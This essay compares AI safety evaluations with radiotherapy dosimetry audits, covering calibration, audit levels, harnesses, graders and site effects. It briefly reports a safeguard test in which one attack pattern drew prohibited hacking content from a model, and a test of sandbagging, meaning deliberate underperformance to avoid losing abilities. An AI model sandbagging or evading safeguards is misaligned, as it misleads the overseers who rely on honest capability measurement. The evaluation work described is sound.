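# Standardised AI safety evaluations across developers and the lessons of multi-centre radiotherapy audits

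## What a radiotherapy audit and an AI safety evaluation each measure

An AI safety evaluation tests what an AI model can do, how well its protections hold, or how it tends to behave, in areas where a failure could cause serious harm. Developers, government institutes and independent organisations run these tests, often with different software, tasks and settings, so it is hard to tell whether one model is more dangerous than another. Radiotherapy, the treatment of cancer with radiation, had a related problem in the 1960s. A 1966 inquiry by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found that about 30% of the hospitals it covered had no instrument for measuring dose or had never recalibrated the one they bought. The remedy was the dosimetry audit, an independent check that a hospital delivers the dose it says it delivers. The IAEA and the World Health Organization have run such audits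 by post since 1969.

In both fields, "site" can mean the place where someone carries out the test. In radiotherapy this is a hospital, and in AI it is a developer, government institute or outside evaluator.

### Dose, and how a hospital can get it wrong

Absorbed dose is the energy that radiation deposits per kilogram of material, measured in grays (Gy), where one gray is one joule per kilogram. The radiation usually comes from a linear accelerator. According to RadiologyInfo's patient guide *Linear Accelerator*, the machine uses microwaves to accelerate electrons, which strike a heavy metal target and produce high-energy X-rays. Metal leaves in the machine's head shape the beam to the tumour, and the head rotates so that the beam can enter the body from many angles.

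A chamber inside the machine's head measures its output in monitor units. The hospital's physicists calibrate the machine by measuring how many grays a given number of monitor units produces at a fixed point in water, at a fixed distance and with a fixed beam size. A computer program called the treatment planning system then uses a mathematical model of the same beam, a scan of the patient and the doctor's prescription to calculate how many monitor units the machine should deliver from each direction.

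Every treatment then relies on the calibration and the beam model. Kry, Peterson and colleagues (2018) note in *Remote beam output audits* that an error in calibrating a beam affects every patient treated with it. Yalvac, Reulens and Reniers note in *Results of a remote audit program of reference and non-reference dosimetry* that a bad beam model in the planning system affects every plan. Such errors can last for years. In July 2004, staff at an Australian centre measured one property of a beam wrongly and entered the figure into the planning system. Patients on that machine received up to 5% less than their prescribed dose until July 2006, according to a notice in *News and Events*. An independent review concluded that the vast majority would come to no harm, but that a few patients in three tumour groups may have suffered a clinical effect. Because of a far larger calibration error at a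 Missouri hospital, 76 patients received on average about 50% more radiation than prescribed between 2004 and 2009, according to *Missouri hospital admits to radiation therapy overdoses* on the trade news site AuntMinnie.

Hospitals check their own machines every morning, and in more detail every month and year, but a hospital that uses a faulty instrument for these checks will tend to confirm its own mistake. For example, physicists correct their dose readings for air pressure, so a barometer that is 1% out puts the dose 1% out. *The Australian Clinical Dosimetry Service* (Williams, Kenny and colleagues, 2012) reports that in their first 18 months, the Australian auditors found at least three barometers with errors of up to 1%.

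According to the IAEA's *Dosimetry auditing*, a dose difference as small as 5% can change the outcome of a treatment. The physicist D. I. Thwaites, in the IAEA's *SSDL Newsletter, No. 70* (2019), gives the general recommendation as a delivered dose within 5–6% of the prescription, at the 95% confidence level. That margin has to cover the whole chain from calibration to treatment, so each step needs to be more accurate than that.

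### A postal audit from start to finish

Yalvac and colleagues describe a Belgian audit of the simplest kind. The auditors send the hospital a plastic holder and sealed pellets of alanine, an amino acid in which radiation causes a lasting, measurable change. The hospital stands the holder in a water tank, fills the tank to the top of the holder, and places a detector 10 cm below the surface. It sets the beam to a 10 by 10 cm square. Its planning system calculates the monitor units for a dose of 8 Gy, and the staff deliver them.

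The pellets then go back to the auditors' laboratory. A spectrometer reads the change in the alanine, and the laboratory converts the signal to grays by comparison with pellets that Germany's national standards institute has irradiated to known doses. The auditors also allow for the machine's output on the day, which drifts slightly and which the hospital measures with its own detectors. What remains is a division:

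ratio = measured dose ÷ stated dose

The stated dose is the dose the hospital calculates or reports. If that is 8.00 Gy and the laboratory finds 7.84 Gy, the ratio is 0.98, and the beam appears to deliver 2% less than the hospital believes. The reading has a standard uncertainty of about 1%, so a ratio of 0.99 would not be a concern. Many audit groups accept ratios within about 5% of 1, a margin called the tolerance, and investigate the rest.

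Kry and colleagues give three possible causes for a ratio outside the tolerance: random noise in the detector, a mistake by the hospital in irradiating it, and an error in the beam's calibration. They estimate that noise explained fewer than 4% of the out-of-tolerance results in their large international collection. Irradiation mistakes are harder to count. The Belgian auditors asked hospitals to photograph the set-up and still could not always tell a misplaced detector from a miscalibrated machine, particularly when the deviation was small. Even when a test measures one physical quantity in a tank of water, part of the result can come from how the site ran it, and the usual way to find out is to repeat the test.

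### The three audit levels

An audit of this kind, in reference conditions, is a **Level I** audit. Reference conditions are the standard depth, distance and field size at which physicists calibrate the machine. The test covers a single point in water and does not closely resemble a real treatment, but an error in the basic output affects every dose that the planning system calculates from it.

**Level II** audits use non-reference conditions. The auditor might ask for a narrow beam, a beam to one side of the centre, a metal wedge in the beam's path, or a block of lung-like material under it. These are harder cases for the planning system. In the Belgian audit, all the 10 by 10 cm beams came within 2% of the planned dose, but only 76% of the small beams did. Because those auditors compared their measurements with the planning system's calculations, they also found a few minor faults in beam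 models that a comparison with the hospital's own measurements would not have revealed. *A comparison of IROC and ACDS on-site audits* allows Level II to include any measurement between the reference check and a test of the full treatment.

That full test is **Level III**, the end-to-end test. The hospital receives a phantom, a test object that holds detectors, and takes it through the same steps as a patient. *Comprehensive end-to-end dosimetry audit for stereotactic body radiotherapy* describes an Australian and New Zealand audit in which the phantom is a plastic chest with lungs, a spine and a 2 cm tumour. Staff scan it, plan a treatment, run their normal checks and irradiate it. The auditors carried out this test at 128 facilities.

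Level III comes closest to measuring the dose a patient would get, but it is the least useful for locating an error, since the scanner, the planning system or the accelerator could each be at fault. Williams and colleagues explain that the Australian service designed its levels to build on one another for this reason. When a Level III result is puzzling, the auditors can go back to a Level II test, for which they supply the image files. This test doesn't use the hospital's scanner, so any remaining discrepancy must have another source.

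### The parts of an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation has more parts that can vary than a radiotherapy measurement in a water tank. It has a model, a harness, tasks, a grader and a score. The model is the trained system that takes in text or images and produces an output. The harness is the software that lets the model carry out a task, which OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says includes the prompts, tools, memory, retries and control logic. Anthropic defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and a grader as the logic that scores some aspect of the result. A grader can be a simple program, a second AI model with a marking scheme, or a person.

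In a test of hacking ability, for example, the task is to break into a simulated computer network and read a certain file. The harness gives the model its instructions and a command line. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and the two repeat this until the model finishes or uses up its budget. Testers usually count the budget in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A grader then checks whether the model obtained the file. Testers run each task several times, because the same model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, and they do this for a set of tasks.

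A model's score depends heavily on how evaluators combine its attempts. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of success on each attempt at a task. Its average score is 20%, but if the rule gives credit for at least one success in five independent attempts, the expected score is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The scoring rule is one of the evaluation settings, meaning all the choices that can change a score without changing the model, such as the harness, token budget and number of attempts. OpenAI cites a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget.

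### Three kinds of safety test, and who runs them

Capability tests measure whether a model can do something, such as carry out a cyberattack or help to make a weapon. METR, an independent evaluator, runs a well-known general test that estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. Testers put much effort into elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and budget to bring out what the model can do, because a poor set-up makes a capable model look harmless.

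Safeguard tests measure whether a model's protections hold against someone trying to get past them. When the UK institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its specialists found one attack pattern that got the model to produce prohibited hacking content across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. A refusal is a success in a safeguard test, but in a capability test it hides what the tester wants to measure. For this reason, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* asks evaluators to record whether the safeguards were on or off.

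Propensity tests measure what a model is likely to do when it has a choice. Apollo Research, another independent evaluator, tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose, known as sandbagging, if it had reason to think that high scores might lead to the removal of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, though its reasoning often contained signs that it suspected a test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists evaluations that remain reliable when a model suspects a test among the urgent research problems.

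Efforts to standardise AI safety testing have the most guidance to build on for capability tests and the least for propensity tests, which measure what a model tends to do. The International Network, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, deals mainly with automatically graded capability tests in its document and excludes safeguard and propensity tests. OpenAI covers capabilities and safeguards, but says that the evaluation of tendencies needs more work.

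### Why a difference in scores is hard to read

A dose of 8 Gy means the same thing at every hospital, so the ratio of measured to stated dose should be 1, whatever the make of the accelerator and whoever owns it. Any deviation is an error, which may lie in the beam, the planning system or the conduct of the audit.

AI models have no such common target, because developers build them to differ from one another and from their predecessors. Suppose one developer reports that its model solved 40% of a set of hacking tasks, and another reports 55% for its own. The second model may be better at hacking, but its testers may also have allowed more attempts, given it better tools, or used a more lenient grader. The part of a result that comes from where and how someone ran the test is called the site effect. Estimating it would require several sites to test the same model.

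The International Network warns that the same underlying model may have materially different capabilities when served by different companies, for instance because they compress it or shorten the text it can take in. It advises evaluators to make a small trial run, compare the results with the developer's reported scores, and look into any large gap. This comparison is the nearest thing in AI to the ratio of measured to stated dose in a dosimetry audit. But the audit uses the auditor's detector as the reference for checking the hospital's figure, while the trial run uses the developer's scores to check the evaluator's own set-up.

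Giving every model an identical test works well for some purposes. OpenAI says a fixed set-up gives readers confidence that a difference in scores reflects the systems and not the measurement. In the same document, it cautions that a standard harness can understate what a model can do if it lacks a feature the model needs. Evaluators may therefore have to choose between identical conditions and a fair test of each model, a choice radiotherapy auditors seldom face.

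Differences between test harnesses can affect decisions about release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an Anthropic policy that sets "Capability Thresholds" and pairs them with "Required Safeguards". Under such a policy, a model tested in a weak harness could fall below a threshold that it would cross in a stronger one, and the developer could then release it with weaker safeguards. The policy also says that the final assessment should include outside evaluations of the company's models "or similar models", where these exist. That is sensible, but a result for a similar model is useful only if the two tests were comparable.

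Clinical trials involving radiotherapy pool patients from many hospitals, so the treatment needs to be the same in each. *Quality Assurance for Clinical Trials* (Ibbott, Haworth and Followill, 2013) describes a trial of a drug for head and neck cancer in which departures from the radiotherapy protocol had a larger effect than the drug. Similarly, if a regulator compares AI models using the developers' own tests, differences in testing could outweigh differences between the models. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI partly addresses this risk. According to the International Network, the code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (whether a result holds outside the test) and reproducibility. But two developers could meet all three requirements with different tasks and budgets, and their scores would still not be comparable.

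## How audits reduce differences between hospitals, and how strong the evidence is

Between 1987 and 2015, the spread in beam calibration between British radiotherapy centres fell from about 1.5% to about 0.4%. Physicists often credit audits for falls like this. For example, *Dosimetric impact of calibration coefficients* attributes the lower variation between hospitals to "the intervention of these audits". Auditors found serious errors, and hospitals corrected them. But over the same period hospitals also bought better machines, switched to simpler calibration rules and grew used to the audit procedure, and these changes would have narrowed the spread too.

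### From a discrepancy to a correction

An audit changes the dose that patients receive only if someone acts on the result. If the ratio of measured to stated dose is outside the tolerance, the auditor and the hospital look for the cause, the hospital corrects it, and the auditor measures the beam again. The IAEA has followed up poor results in this way since 1996, according to its *SSDL Newsletter* (2019). IAEA staff contact the hospital's physicists and, if necessary, recruit a local or international expert to help them. Regular participants usually get a result four to six months after applying, but the IAEA handles urgent requests much faster.

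Auditors look for the cause of a discrepancy by phone and email, and by checking the hospital's calibration worksheets. Kry and colleagues describe 29 confirmed calibration errors, which affected 93 beams. Seven of the errors were larger than 8%. No single cause dominated. Some hospitals had a worksheet that multiplied the factors wrongly, while others used a broken instrument, entered a wrong number or left out a step of the protocol.

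Repeat audits are useful even for hospitals that pass. Auditors found 12 of the 29 errors only at a later audit of the same beam. In eight of these, the original calibration was correct and the hospital introduced the error afterwards. In the other four, the beam had passed every year, but the auditors noticed that it was always high or always low.

Follow-up after an audit is often incomplete. Kry and colleagues report that in most cases where a result was outside the tolerance, the auditors never learned the cause or how the hospital resolved it. In Belgium, hospitals could choose whether to have a follow-up audit.

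Hospitals can also learn by comparing their results with those of their peers. A centre whose beam is 2.5% out may pass an audit, but its physicists would want to know if every other centre with the same machine is within 1%. *National radiotherapy dosimetry audit in the UK* (Misson, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) describes a planned database that would let a British centre compare its results anonymously with the national figures, or with those of centres that have similar equipment. The database was still only planned after three decades of audits, partly because the regional audit groups had each developed their own methods and could not compare their results directly, even though they used the same unit of dose. The groups are now introducing national templates, because they need a common procedure to pool their data.

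### The first British comparison

The first national comparison ran from 1987 to 1991. *A dosimetric intercomparison of megavoltage photon beams in UK radiotherapy centres* (Thwaites, Williams and colleagues, 1992) reports that it covered all 64 UK centres. Misson and colleagues give the number as 62, but the original paper is the better source, and a later review co-written by Thwaites also gives 64.

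That review, *Radiotherapy dosimetry audit* (Clark, Aird and colleagues, 2015), describes how the physicists organised the work with very little money. Manufacturers lent equipment and volunteers did the measuring. The organisers divided the country into eight areas, each with one auditor who visited every centre in it. That auditor then took the equipment to a centre in the next area and measured there with that area's auditor before handing it over. This overlap let the auditors check that they were all working in the same way. Without it, a difference between two areas could have come from the auditors themselves.

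The auditors placed an ionisation chamber, a small air-filled detector, in a block of epoxy resin that behaves much like water under radiation. They measured 100 X-ray beams and 61 beams from cobalt-60 machines, which use a radioactive source instead of an accelerator. On average, the measured dose was within 0.3% of the stated dose. The standard deviation, a measure of how much the results varied, was 1.5% for the X-ray beams and 1.4% for the cobalt beams. Overall, 97% of the beams were within 3% of the stated dose.

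The auditors also asked each centre to plan a three-beam treatment for a uniform phantom and for one with a lung-like insert. They measured the dose at five points in each. The standard deviation was 2.7% in the uniform phantom and 3.5% in the one with the insert, about twice the spread found when the test did not include the planning system.

One visit uncovered a miscalibrated cobalt machine in Exeter that had given a significant number of patients 25% too much radiation. According to Clark and colleagues, the discovery led directly to quality management systems in British radiotherapy. Misson and colleagues count two centres with calibration errors above 5% and nine with errors in their planning systems, such as a wrong correction for lung density.

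The auditors probably missed at least one serious planning error. Their draft protocol tested each centre's planning system in two arrangements, one with the radiation source at a fixed distance from the patient's surface and one with the beams centred on a fixed point inside the patient. To save time, they let each centre be tested only in the arrangement it used more often. Clark and colleagues write that the full protocol might have exposed the error years earlier.

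### How far the British spread fell

Later national audits found a smaller spread for high-energy photon beams:

| Period | Measurements | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1987–1991 | 100 X-ray beams, as part of a survey of all 64 centres | 1.5% |
| 1994–1996 | 52 beams, one at each of 52 centres | 1.0% |
| 2003–2015 | Visits by the National Physical Laboratory | 0.7% |
| Up to 2015 | The last 20 measurements | 0.4% |

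The average difference between measured and stated dose was 0.3% throughout. British hospitals were, on average, delivering the right dose from the start, and over time they came to agree more closely with one another.

The four figures come from audits that differed in design. The 1994–1996 audit mixed 16 cobalt beams with 36 accelerator beams. The later figures come from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which keeps the UK's primary radiation standards and at first visited only one centre per region each year. The 0.4% standard deviation is also imprecise because it is based on 20 measurements. If the results follow a normal distribution, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 0.6%, which is still well below the 1.5% of the first comparison.

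The spread also includes the auditors' own measurement error. If hospitals truly differ with a standard deviation of *h*, and the auditors' random error has a standard deviation of *a*, the observed spread is:

observed spread = √(*h*² + *a*²)

Better measurement by the auditors would therefore reduce the published figure even if no hospital changed anything.

The UK also changed its calibration rules in 1990, when it adopted a new code of practice for photon beams. The new code based calibration on a standard for absorbed dose in water, which is much closer to what a patient receives than the earlier standard for radiation in air. This change could explain some of the fall from 1.5% to 1.0%, because the first comparison began before the code came out and the second came after. It is a weaker explanation for the later fall to 0.4%, since the same code was still in force in 2015, although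 hospitals may have become better at applying it.

The evidence for electron beams, which doctors use for shallow tumours, is harder to interpret. The standard deviation fell from 1.8% in the mid-1990s to 0.7% in a regional audit in 2002–2003, and then to 0.4% in NPL's audits. But the UK introduced a new electron code at about the time of the regional audit, so it is hard to separate the effect of the audits from that of the code. Clark and colleagues list better primary standards, codes of practice, quality management systems and audits as the likely causes of the overall improvement, but do not estimate how much each contributed.

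Two other results help to interpret the 0.4%. The first comes from a 2009 national electron audit, in which every beam passed the simple, familiar reference test, with a tolerance of 2.5%. When the auditors tried a harder test, using a small rectangular field, only 90% of the results were within 5%, and three departments were off by more than 10%.

The second concerns the difference between an audit day and ordinary days. Bolt, Clark and colleagues, in *A multi-centre analysis of radiotherapy beam output measurement*, collected hospitals' own routine measurements from 204 British machines over the first half of 2015. Output varied around its initial calibration with a standard deviation of 0.8%. It drifted upwards by an average of 0.9% a year, and on some machines by more than 5% a year. Hospitals recalibrated 42 machines during those six months. Much of the work of keeping doses consistent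 therefore happens between audits. NPL does not examine a centre's paperwork or procedures in its reference audit, so a good result does not show how well the centre does this work.

### The Belgian audit and its three explanations

Yalvac and colleagues published more recent results in 2026, covering 224 beams that Belgian hospitals irradiated between September 2016 and December 2024. The average gap between the measured and calculated dose was about 1%. The gap hardly changed over the period for standard 10 by 10 cm beams, but for small beams it fell from 1.4% in 2017 to 1.0% in 2024. They call this a slight positive trend, "or at least a status-quo".

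The paper reports one small beam outside the 5% tolerance in its abstract and discussion, but two in its results section. About 160 beams had the small-field test, so the failure rate is around 1% either way.

Yalvac and colleagues suggest three reasons for the improvement: hospitals were installing many new accelerators, staff were getting used to the audit procedure, and the auditors had made their own technique more robust. New accelerators may well give patients a more accurate dose, but hospitals can buy them without being audited. The other two changes affect how well the test works, and could improve the results without any change in treatment.

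Unfamiliarity with an audit can greatly distort its results. Clark and colleagues describe a British postal audit of intensity-modulated radiotherapy, a technique that varies the strength of the beam across the tumour. Among the 57 centres that took part, three measurements were out by 77%, 29% and 14% because of mistakes in carrying out the audit, none of which affected patients. If the same staff had set up the detectors correctly the next time, the spread of results would have been much smaller, even with no change in treatment.

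In radiotherapy, this kind of improvement makes it harder to tell whether patients are better off, but in AI evaluation it would be valuable in itself. If developers and outside evaluators learned to run the same procedure the same way, site effects would shrink and their scores would be easier to compare, even though the models had not changed.

The Belgian data are also limited as evidence that audits work because the results on standard beams had little room to improve. If the 1% uncertainty in reading the alanine pellets were all random error, it would produce an average gap of about 0.8% even for perfect beams.

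The other limit is that the dataset contains only the final result where a hospital had a follow-up audit, which happened for about 5% of beams. A hospital that failed, fixed its beam and then passed is recorded only as a pass. The auditors also left out results with a known human error, such as a wrong field size. These choices are reasonable for describing the state of Belgian radiotherapy, but they prevent readers from comparing first and second results to see what the audit itself achieved.

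### Fifty years of postal audits

The IAEA and the World Health Organization have the longest record, from their postal audit service for low- and middle-income countries. *50 Years of the IAEA/WHO postal dose audit programme for radiotherapy* (Izewska, Bokulic and colleagues, 2020) analyses 13,756 results. About half were within 5% of the stated dose in the early years, compared with 99% at the end of the period.

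According to the IAEA, 96–97% of results are now acceptable at the first check, rising to about 99% once hospitals that passed at the second attempt are included. Those last two or three percentage points are the part of the improvement that comes most directly from follow-up. There would have been more to correct in the early 1990s, when only 65–70% of results were acceptable.

*Intercomparison and remote dosimetry audits* (Ramachandran, Ahmad Fadzil and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower average pass rate of 90% for 2022. However, the IAEA programme it describes also includes irregular and small beams, so this figure may not refer to the same test.

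The IAEA attributes the long-term rise mainly to scientific and technical progress, greater interest in quality assurance and regular participation in audits. Its data allow a partial check. The service tested only cobalt machines until 1991, when it added accelerators. Between 2008 and 2018, 96% of accelerator beams were within 5%, compared with 88% of cobalt beams. The combined rate was about 94%, and it would have been 88% if all the machines had still been cobalt units. The switch to accelerators therefore accounts for only about 6 points of a rise of more than 40.

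Results for cobalt machines themselves improved a great deal, but audits are not the only possible reason. Older machines did worse, with only about 70% of results acceptable for those over 30 years old, compared with over 90% for those under 10. Izewska and colleagues also found more accurate doses at hospitals that used modern calibration protocols.

The most informative comparison is between first-time and returning hospitals. *The IAEA/WHO TLD postal programme for radiotherapy hospitals* (Izewska and Andreo, 2000) reports that 65% of newcomers had acceptable results, compared with more than 80% of hospitals audited before. In the decade before the 2019 newsletter, the figures were 88% for newcomers and 96% for regular participants.

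Hospitals that had been audited before did better in both periods, as one would expect if audits help. Part of the gap may have other causes, since hospitals that return for more audits may have been better run to begin with, and their staff already know how to set up the detectors. The IAEA found that teaching material on the set-up and calculations cut trivial mistakes by about half.

But the pass rate also rose by 23 points among newcomers, which had never had an IAEA audit before. This rise is larger than the gap between newcomers and experienced hospitals in either period. It suggests that much of the improvement came from changes across the whole field, such as better equipment, protocols and training, although some newcomers may have benefited indirectly from national audits or staff who had trained elsewhere.

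### What audits can take credit for

The case for audits is strongest where auditors can identify a specific error, as in Exeter. *Dosimetric inter-institutional comparison in European radiotherapy centres* (Gershkevitsh, Pesznyak and colleagues) provides similar evidence for planning systems. Auditors visited 60 centres in eight European countries and compared calculated doses with measurements in a phantom shaped like a chest. They found problems that needed action in about 10% of the datasets. Half of these came from the data or beam model in the planning system, 39% from the beam calibration, and the rest from mechanical faults.

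Twelve of the centres in the same study used a similar combination of accelerator and planning software, yet the share of measurements that failed varied widely between them and reached 39% in the worst case. The difference came from how each centre had set up its software, which an outside measurement could reveal but a new machine would not have fixed. After the audit, centres that had been using the simpler type of calculation changed their practice.

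The evidence that audits improve hospitals in general is mixed. *Beam Output Audit results within the EORTC Radiation Oncology Group network* (Hurkmans, Christiaens and colleagues, 2016), a study of hospitals in a European clinical trials network, cites an early European study in which 15 beams were off by more than 6%. All 15 were at centres that had not taken part in an audit in the previous five years. This fits the view that audits work, but it is hard to judge how strongly it supports that view without knowing how many of the accurate beams also came from such centres.

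Hurkmans and colleagues found no link between the results and the year of the audit in their own data from 2005 to 2013, and no clear improvement at centres that submitted more than one report. This is only weak evidence that audits had stopped helping, because over 90% of beams were already within 3%, which left little to improve, and 64% of the centres had submitted only one report. Centres may also have sent in only their better results. Hurkmans and colleagues nevertheless argue that trial organisers could drop the basic beam check without losing quality, because most departures from trial protocols now arise elsewhere, for instance when doctors outline the tumour.

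Kry and colleagues analysed over 210,000 results from four audit organisations and found that the share of results outside the tolerance continued to fall after 2010. Calibration protocols had not changed much in that period, which rules out one of the usual explanations, but the audits had not changed much either. They write that the reason is "not obvious", and suggest better training and greater familiarity with the protocols, with feedback from audits as a possible contributor.

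Audits exposed errors and led to corrections, some of which spared patients serious harm. They probably also helped reduce the differences between British hospitals, but nobody can say by how much, because the first national comparison covered every centre in the country and left no unaudited group to compare them with.

Organisers of a similar programme for AI evaluations could collect better evidence from the start. They could publish each site's first result alongside the corrected one, and record whether a discrepancy came from the model or from how the site ran the test. They could also have sites join at different times, in random order, and use those still waiting to measure how much results improve without the programme.

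## Reference detectors and the graders that take their place

An audit can correct a hospital only if the auditor's measurement is more reliable than the hospital's own. Radiotherapy auditors get this reliability from a reference detector, which they can link step by step to a national standard for dose. In an AI evaluation, the grader takes the detector's place by turning what a model did into a result. Evaluators can check a grader against human judgement, but they have no national standard of safety for checking that judgement.

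### How an alanine pellet becomes a dose

The Belgian auditors use alanine pellets a little under 5 mm wide and 3 mm thick. Radiation breaks some of the alanine molecules, leaving free radicals, which are fragments with an unpaired electron. An unpaired electron behaves like a tiny magnet, so in a magnetic field it absorbs microwaves of a particular frequency. A spectrometer measures this absorption, a technique called electron paramagnetic resonance. According to *Optimization and Performance Assessment of a Low-Dose Alanine Electron Paramagnetic Resonance Dosimetry*, the number of radicals is proportional to the dose, and reading a pellet does not destroy the signal. According to an *ACPSEM position paper*, from the Australasian professional body for medical physicists, the pellets are left for 24 to 48 hours to stabilise before they are read.

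To convert the signal to grays, the laboratory uses a set of pellets that it receives every year from Germany's national standards institute, the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB). PTB irradiates them with up to 25 Gy in a cobalt-60 beam. Yalvac and colleagues compare each audit pellet with 25 Gy pellets from this set that they read on the same day. In simplified form:

dose = 25 Gy × (signal per milligram of the audit pellet ÷ signal per milligram of the 25 Gy pellets) × correction factors

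The correction factors account for differences between the two irradiations. For example, the signal grows by about 0.18% for each extra degree of temperature during irradiation, so the auditors ask hospitals to monitor the water temperature. The signal also fades by about 0.2% a month. Another factor corrects for the difference between PTB's cobalt beam and the hospital's accelerator. The auditors make no correction for position, so any error from a misplaced pellet stays in the audit result.

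This link from the audit pellet through PTB's pellets to PTB's own standard is an example of traceability. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes traceability as an unbroken chain of calibrations that connects a measurement to recognised standards, with an uncertainty at each stage.

A yearly calibration does not catch faults that develop between calibrations, so the laboratory also reads eight control pellets from the PTB set on every day that it reads audit pellets. Four have a dose of 5 or 7.5 Gy and four have a dose of 15 Gy. On most days, the readings were within 0.5% of the known dose. In February and March 2018, a fault in the spectrometer made the deviation exceed 1% and keep growing, so the auditors stopped reading pellets until April. Without the control pellets, they could have mistaken the fault for a change in the hospitals' beams.

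### What the detector can tell apart

Yalvac and colleagues list the sources of uncertainty for a set of four pellets irradiated with 8 Gy. The primary standard contributes 0.30%, the audit pellets and their reading 0.93%, and the 25 Gy comparison pellets 0.25%. Independent uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(0.30² + 0.93² + 0.25²) ≈ 1.01%

In the earlier example, the detector measured 7.84 Gy against a stated dose of 8.00 Gy. This 2% deviation is almost exactly two standard uncertainties, which give a range of about 7.68 to 8.00 Gy around the measurement. If the beam were perfect, errors in the reading alone would produce a deviation this large about one time in twenty. A 2% deviation is therefore about the smallest that this detector can distinguish from zero, while a 5% deviation is far too large to come from errors in the reading.

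Almost half of the total uncertainty, in squared terms, comes from using the pellets in conditions that differ from those of the calibration. The hospital's beam is not a cobalt beam, which adds 0.45%, and the pellets' surroundings differ, which adds 0.50%. New equipment can add further differences. The ACPSEM paper reports that alanine's response rises by about 0.5% per tesla of magnetic field, which matters for accelerators with a built-in MRI scanner.

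An uncertainty budget cannot include an effect that nobody has noticed. NIST, the US national standards institute, ran a postal alanine service for industrial users with an uncertainty below 2% at two standard uncertainties. *An Absorbed-Dose/Dose-Rate Dependence for the Alanine-EPR Dosimetry System* then described a previously unreported effect, in which the pellets' response depended on how fast they received their dose.

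Laboratories can look for hidden errors by measuring the same dose in different ways. *Alanine/EPR dosimetry for mailed intercomparison at ocular proton therapy facilities* describes a comparison in which an Italian and a Polish institute calibrated their alanine directly in a proton beam, while the Belgian laboratory calibrated its own in a cobalt beam and applied a correction. If the results disagree, at least one of the two methods contains an error.

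### Six auditors, one known dose

A comparison using film showed how much the reading alone can vary, even among specialists. Radiation darkens the film, so a single sheet gives a map of the dose, while a pellet gives the dose at only one point. To convert the darkening into a dose in grays, staff scan the film, and software compares the scan with those of calibration films that received known doses.

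At the IAEA's request, Australia's radiation protection agency led development of an audit for this process, according to ARPANSA (2024). Six organisations that audit hospitals took part in the pilot, including the IAEA, NPL and the Belgian group. *An international film dosimetry intercomparison to establish a multi-center audit framework* (Beveridge, Alves and colleagues, 2024) describes how a host irradiated films from a single box with about 5.1 Gy and gave each participant two of them without revealing the dose. Participants also received calibration films from the host and blank film for making their own.

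Each participant first used its own scanner and software. The results ranged from 12.4% too low to 12.9% too high, although every film had received practically the same dose. Beveridge and colleagues then changed one part of the process at a time:

| Scanning | Processing | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Each participant | Each participant, with the host's calibration films | 7.2% |
| Each participant | Each participant, with its own calibration films | 6.5% |
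| Each participant | Three software vendors | 3.7% |
| Each participant | Two in-house programs, run by their expert users | 2.7% |
| One scanner at NPL | The same two in-house programs | 2.3% |

The two sets of calibration films gave doses that differed by only 0.13% on average. Most of the spread came from how the participants processed their scans. Three of them used commercial software, and their results had a standard deviation of 9.3%. When the vendors processed the same scans, the standard deviations were 1.7%, 6.0% and 3.0%. Moving to a single scanner then reduced the spread from 2.7% to 2.3%, which could be chance with so few films. The remaining 2.3% matches Beveridge and colleagues' estimate of the method's total uncertainty, and unevenness in the film is the largest source of that uncertainty.

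A congress report by ESTRO (2025), the European society for radiotherapy, describes variability falling from above 10% to 2.3%, but the first figure appears to be a range and the second is a standard deviation. The standard deviation fell from about 7% to 2.3%, which is still a large improvement.

The pilot also showed that a normal-looking result can hide a serious mistake. One participant had assigned the calibration doses in reverse, with high doses for the films that had received low ones. Its result was only 6% too high, within the range of the others, because the test dose lay near the middle of the calibration range, where the correct and reversed curves cross. The mistake was discovered because the dose map had a dip where there should have been a peak. Another participant had different staff repeat the processing, and their answers agreed within 0.1%. But its original results were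 up to 6% too low, so the staff were repeating the same error.

The obvious remedy is central reading, in which one laboratory reads every site's detectors. *Comprehensive end-to-end dosimetry audit for stereotactic body radiotherapy* reports that the Australian audit service scans all its audit films on one scanner at its own site. *Gafchromic EBT3 film provides equivalent dosimetric performance to EBT-XD film* adds that staff test this scanner every two weeks with filters of fixed darkness, which serve the same purpose as the Belgian control pellets. These tests are essential because an error in a central scanner affects every hospital's result. Central reading also does not test whether a hospital can read its own films correctly, which matters if the hospital uses film to check patients' treatments.

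### From exact answers to human judgement

The simplest grader in an AI evaluation is a program that looks for an exact answer, such as the contents of a file that the model had to find. It always gives the same verdict on the same output, but it can fail a correct answer over a trivial difference. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in a Hindi test, where a tool, rather than a grader, required names to match exactly. One model translated the names into English and failed the task, while another left them in Hindi and succeeded.

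Longer answers need a rubric, a marking scheme that sets out what a response must contain to earn each score. A model grader, an AI model that applies the rubric, is cheap enough to mark thousands of responses, but its marks depend on its instructions. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) cites research in which different instructions led to substantially different performance. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that the marking scale also matters, with the closest agreement with humans on a scale from 0 to 5. Two developers using the same tasks and grader model could therefore get different scores because they worded the rubric differently.

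Human annotators are the usual check on a model grader, but in the joint test that Seah and colleagues describe, they sometimes reached different verdicts on the same record of a model's actions. Some tended to give a pass or a fail where others would mark the case as impossible to assess.

### How often model graders and people disagree

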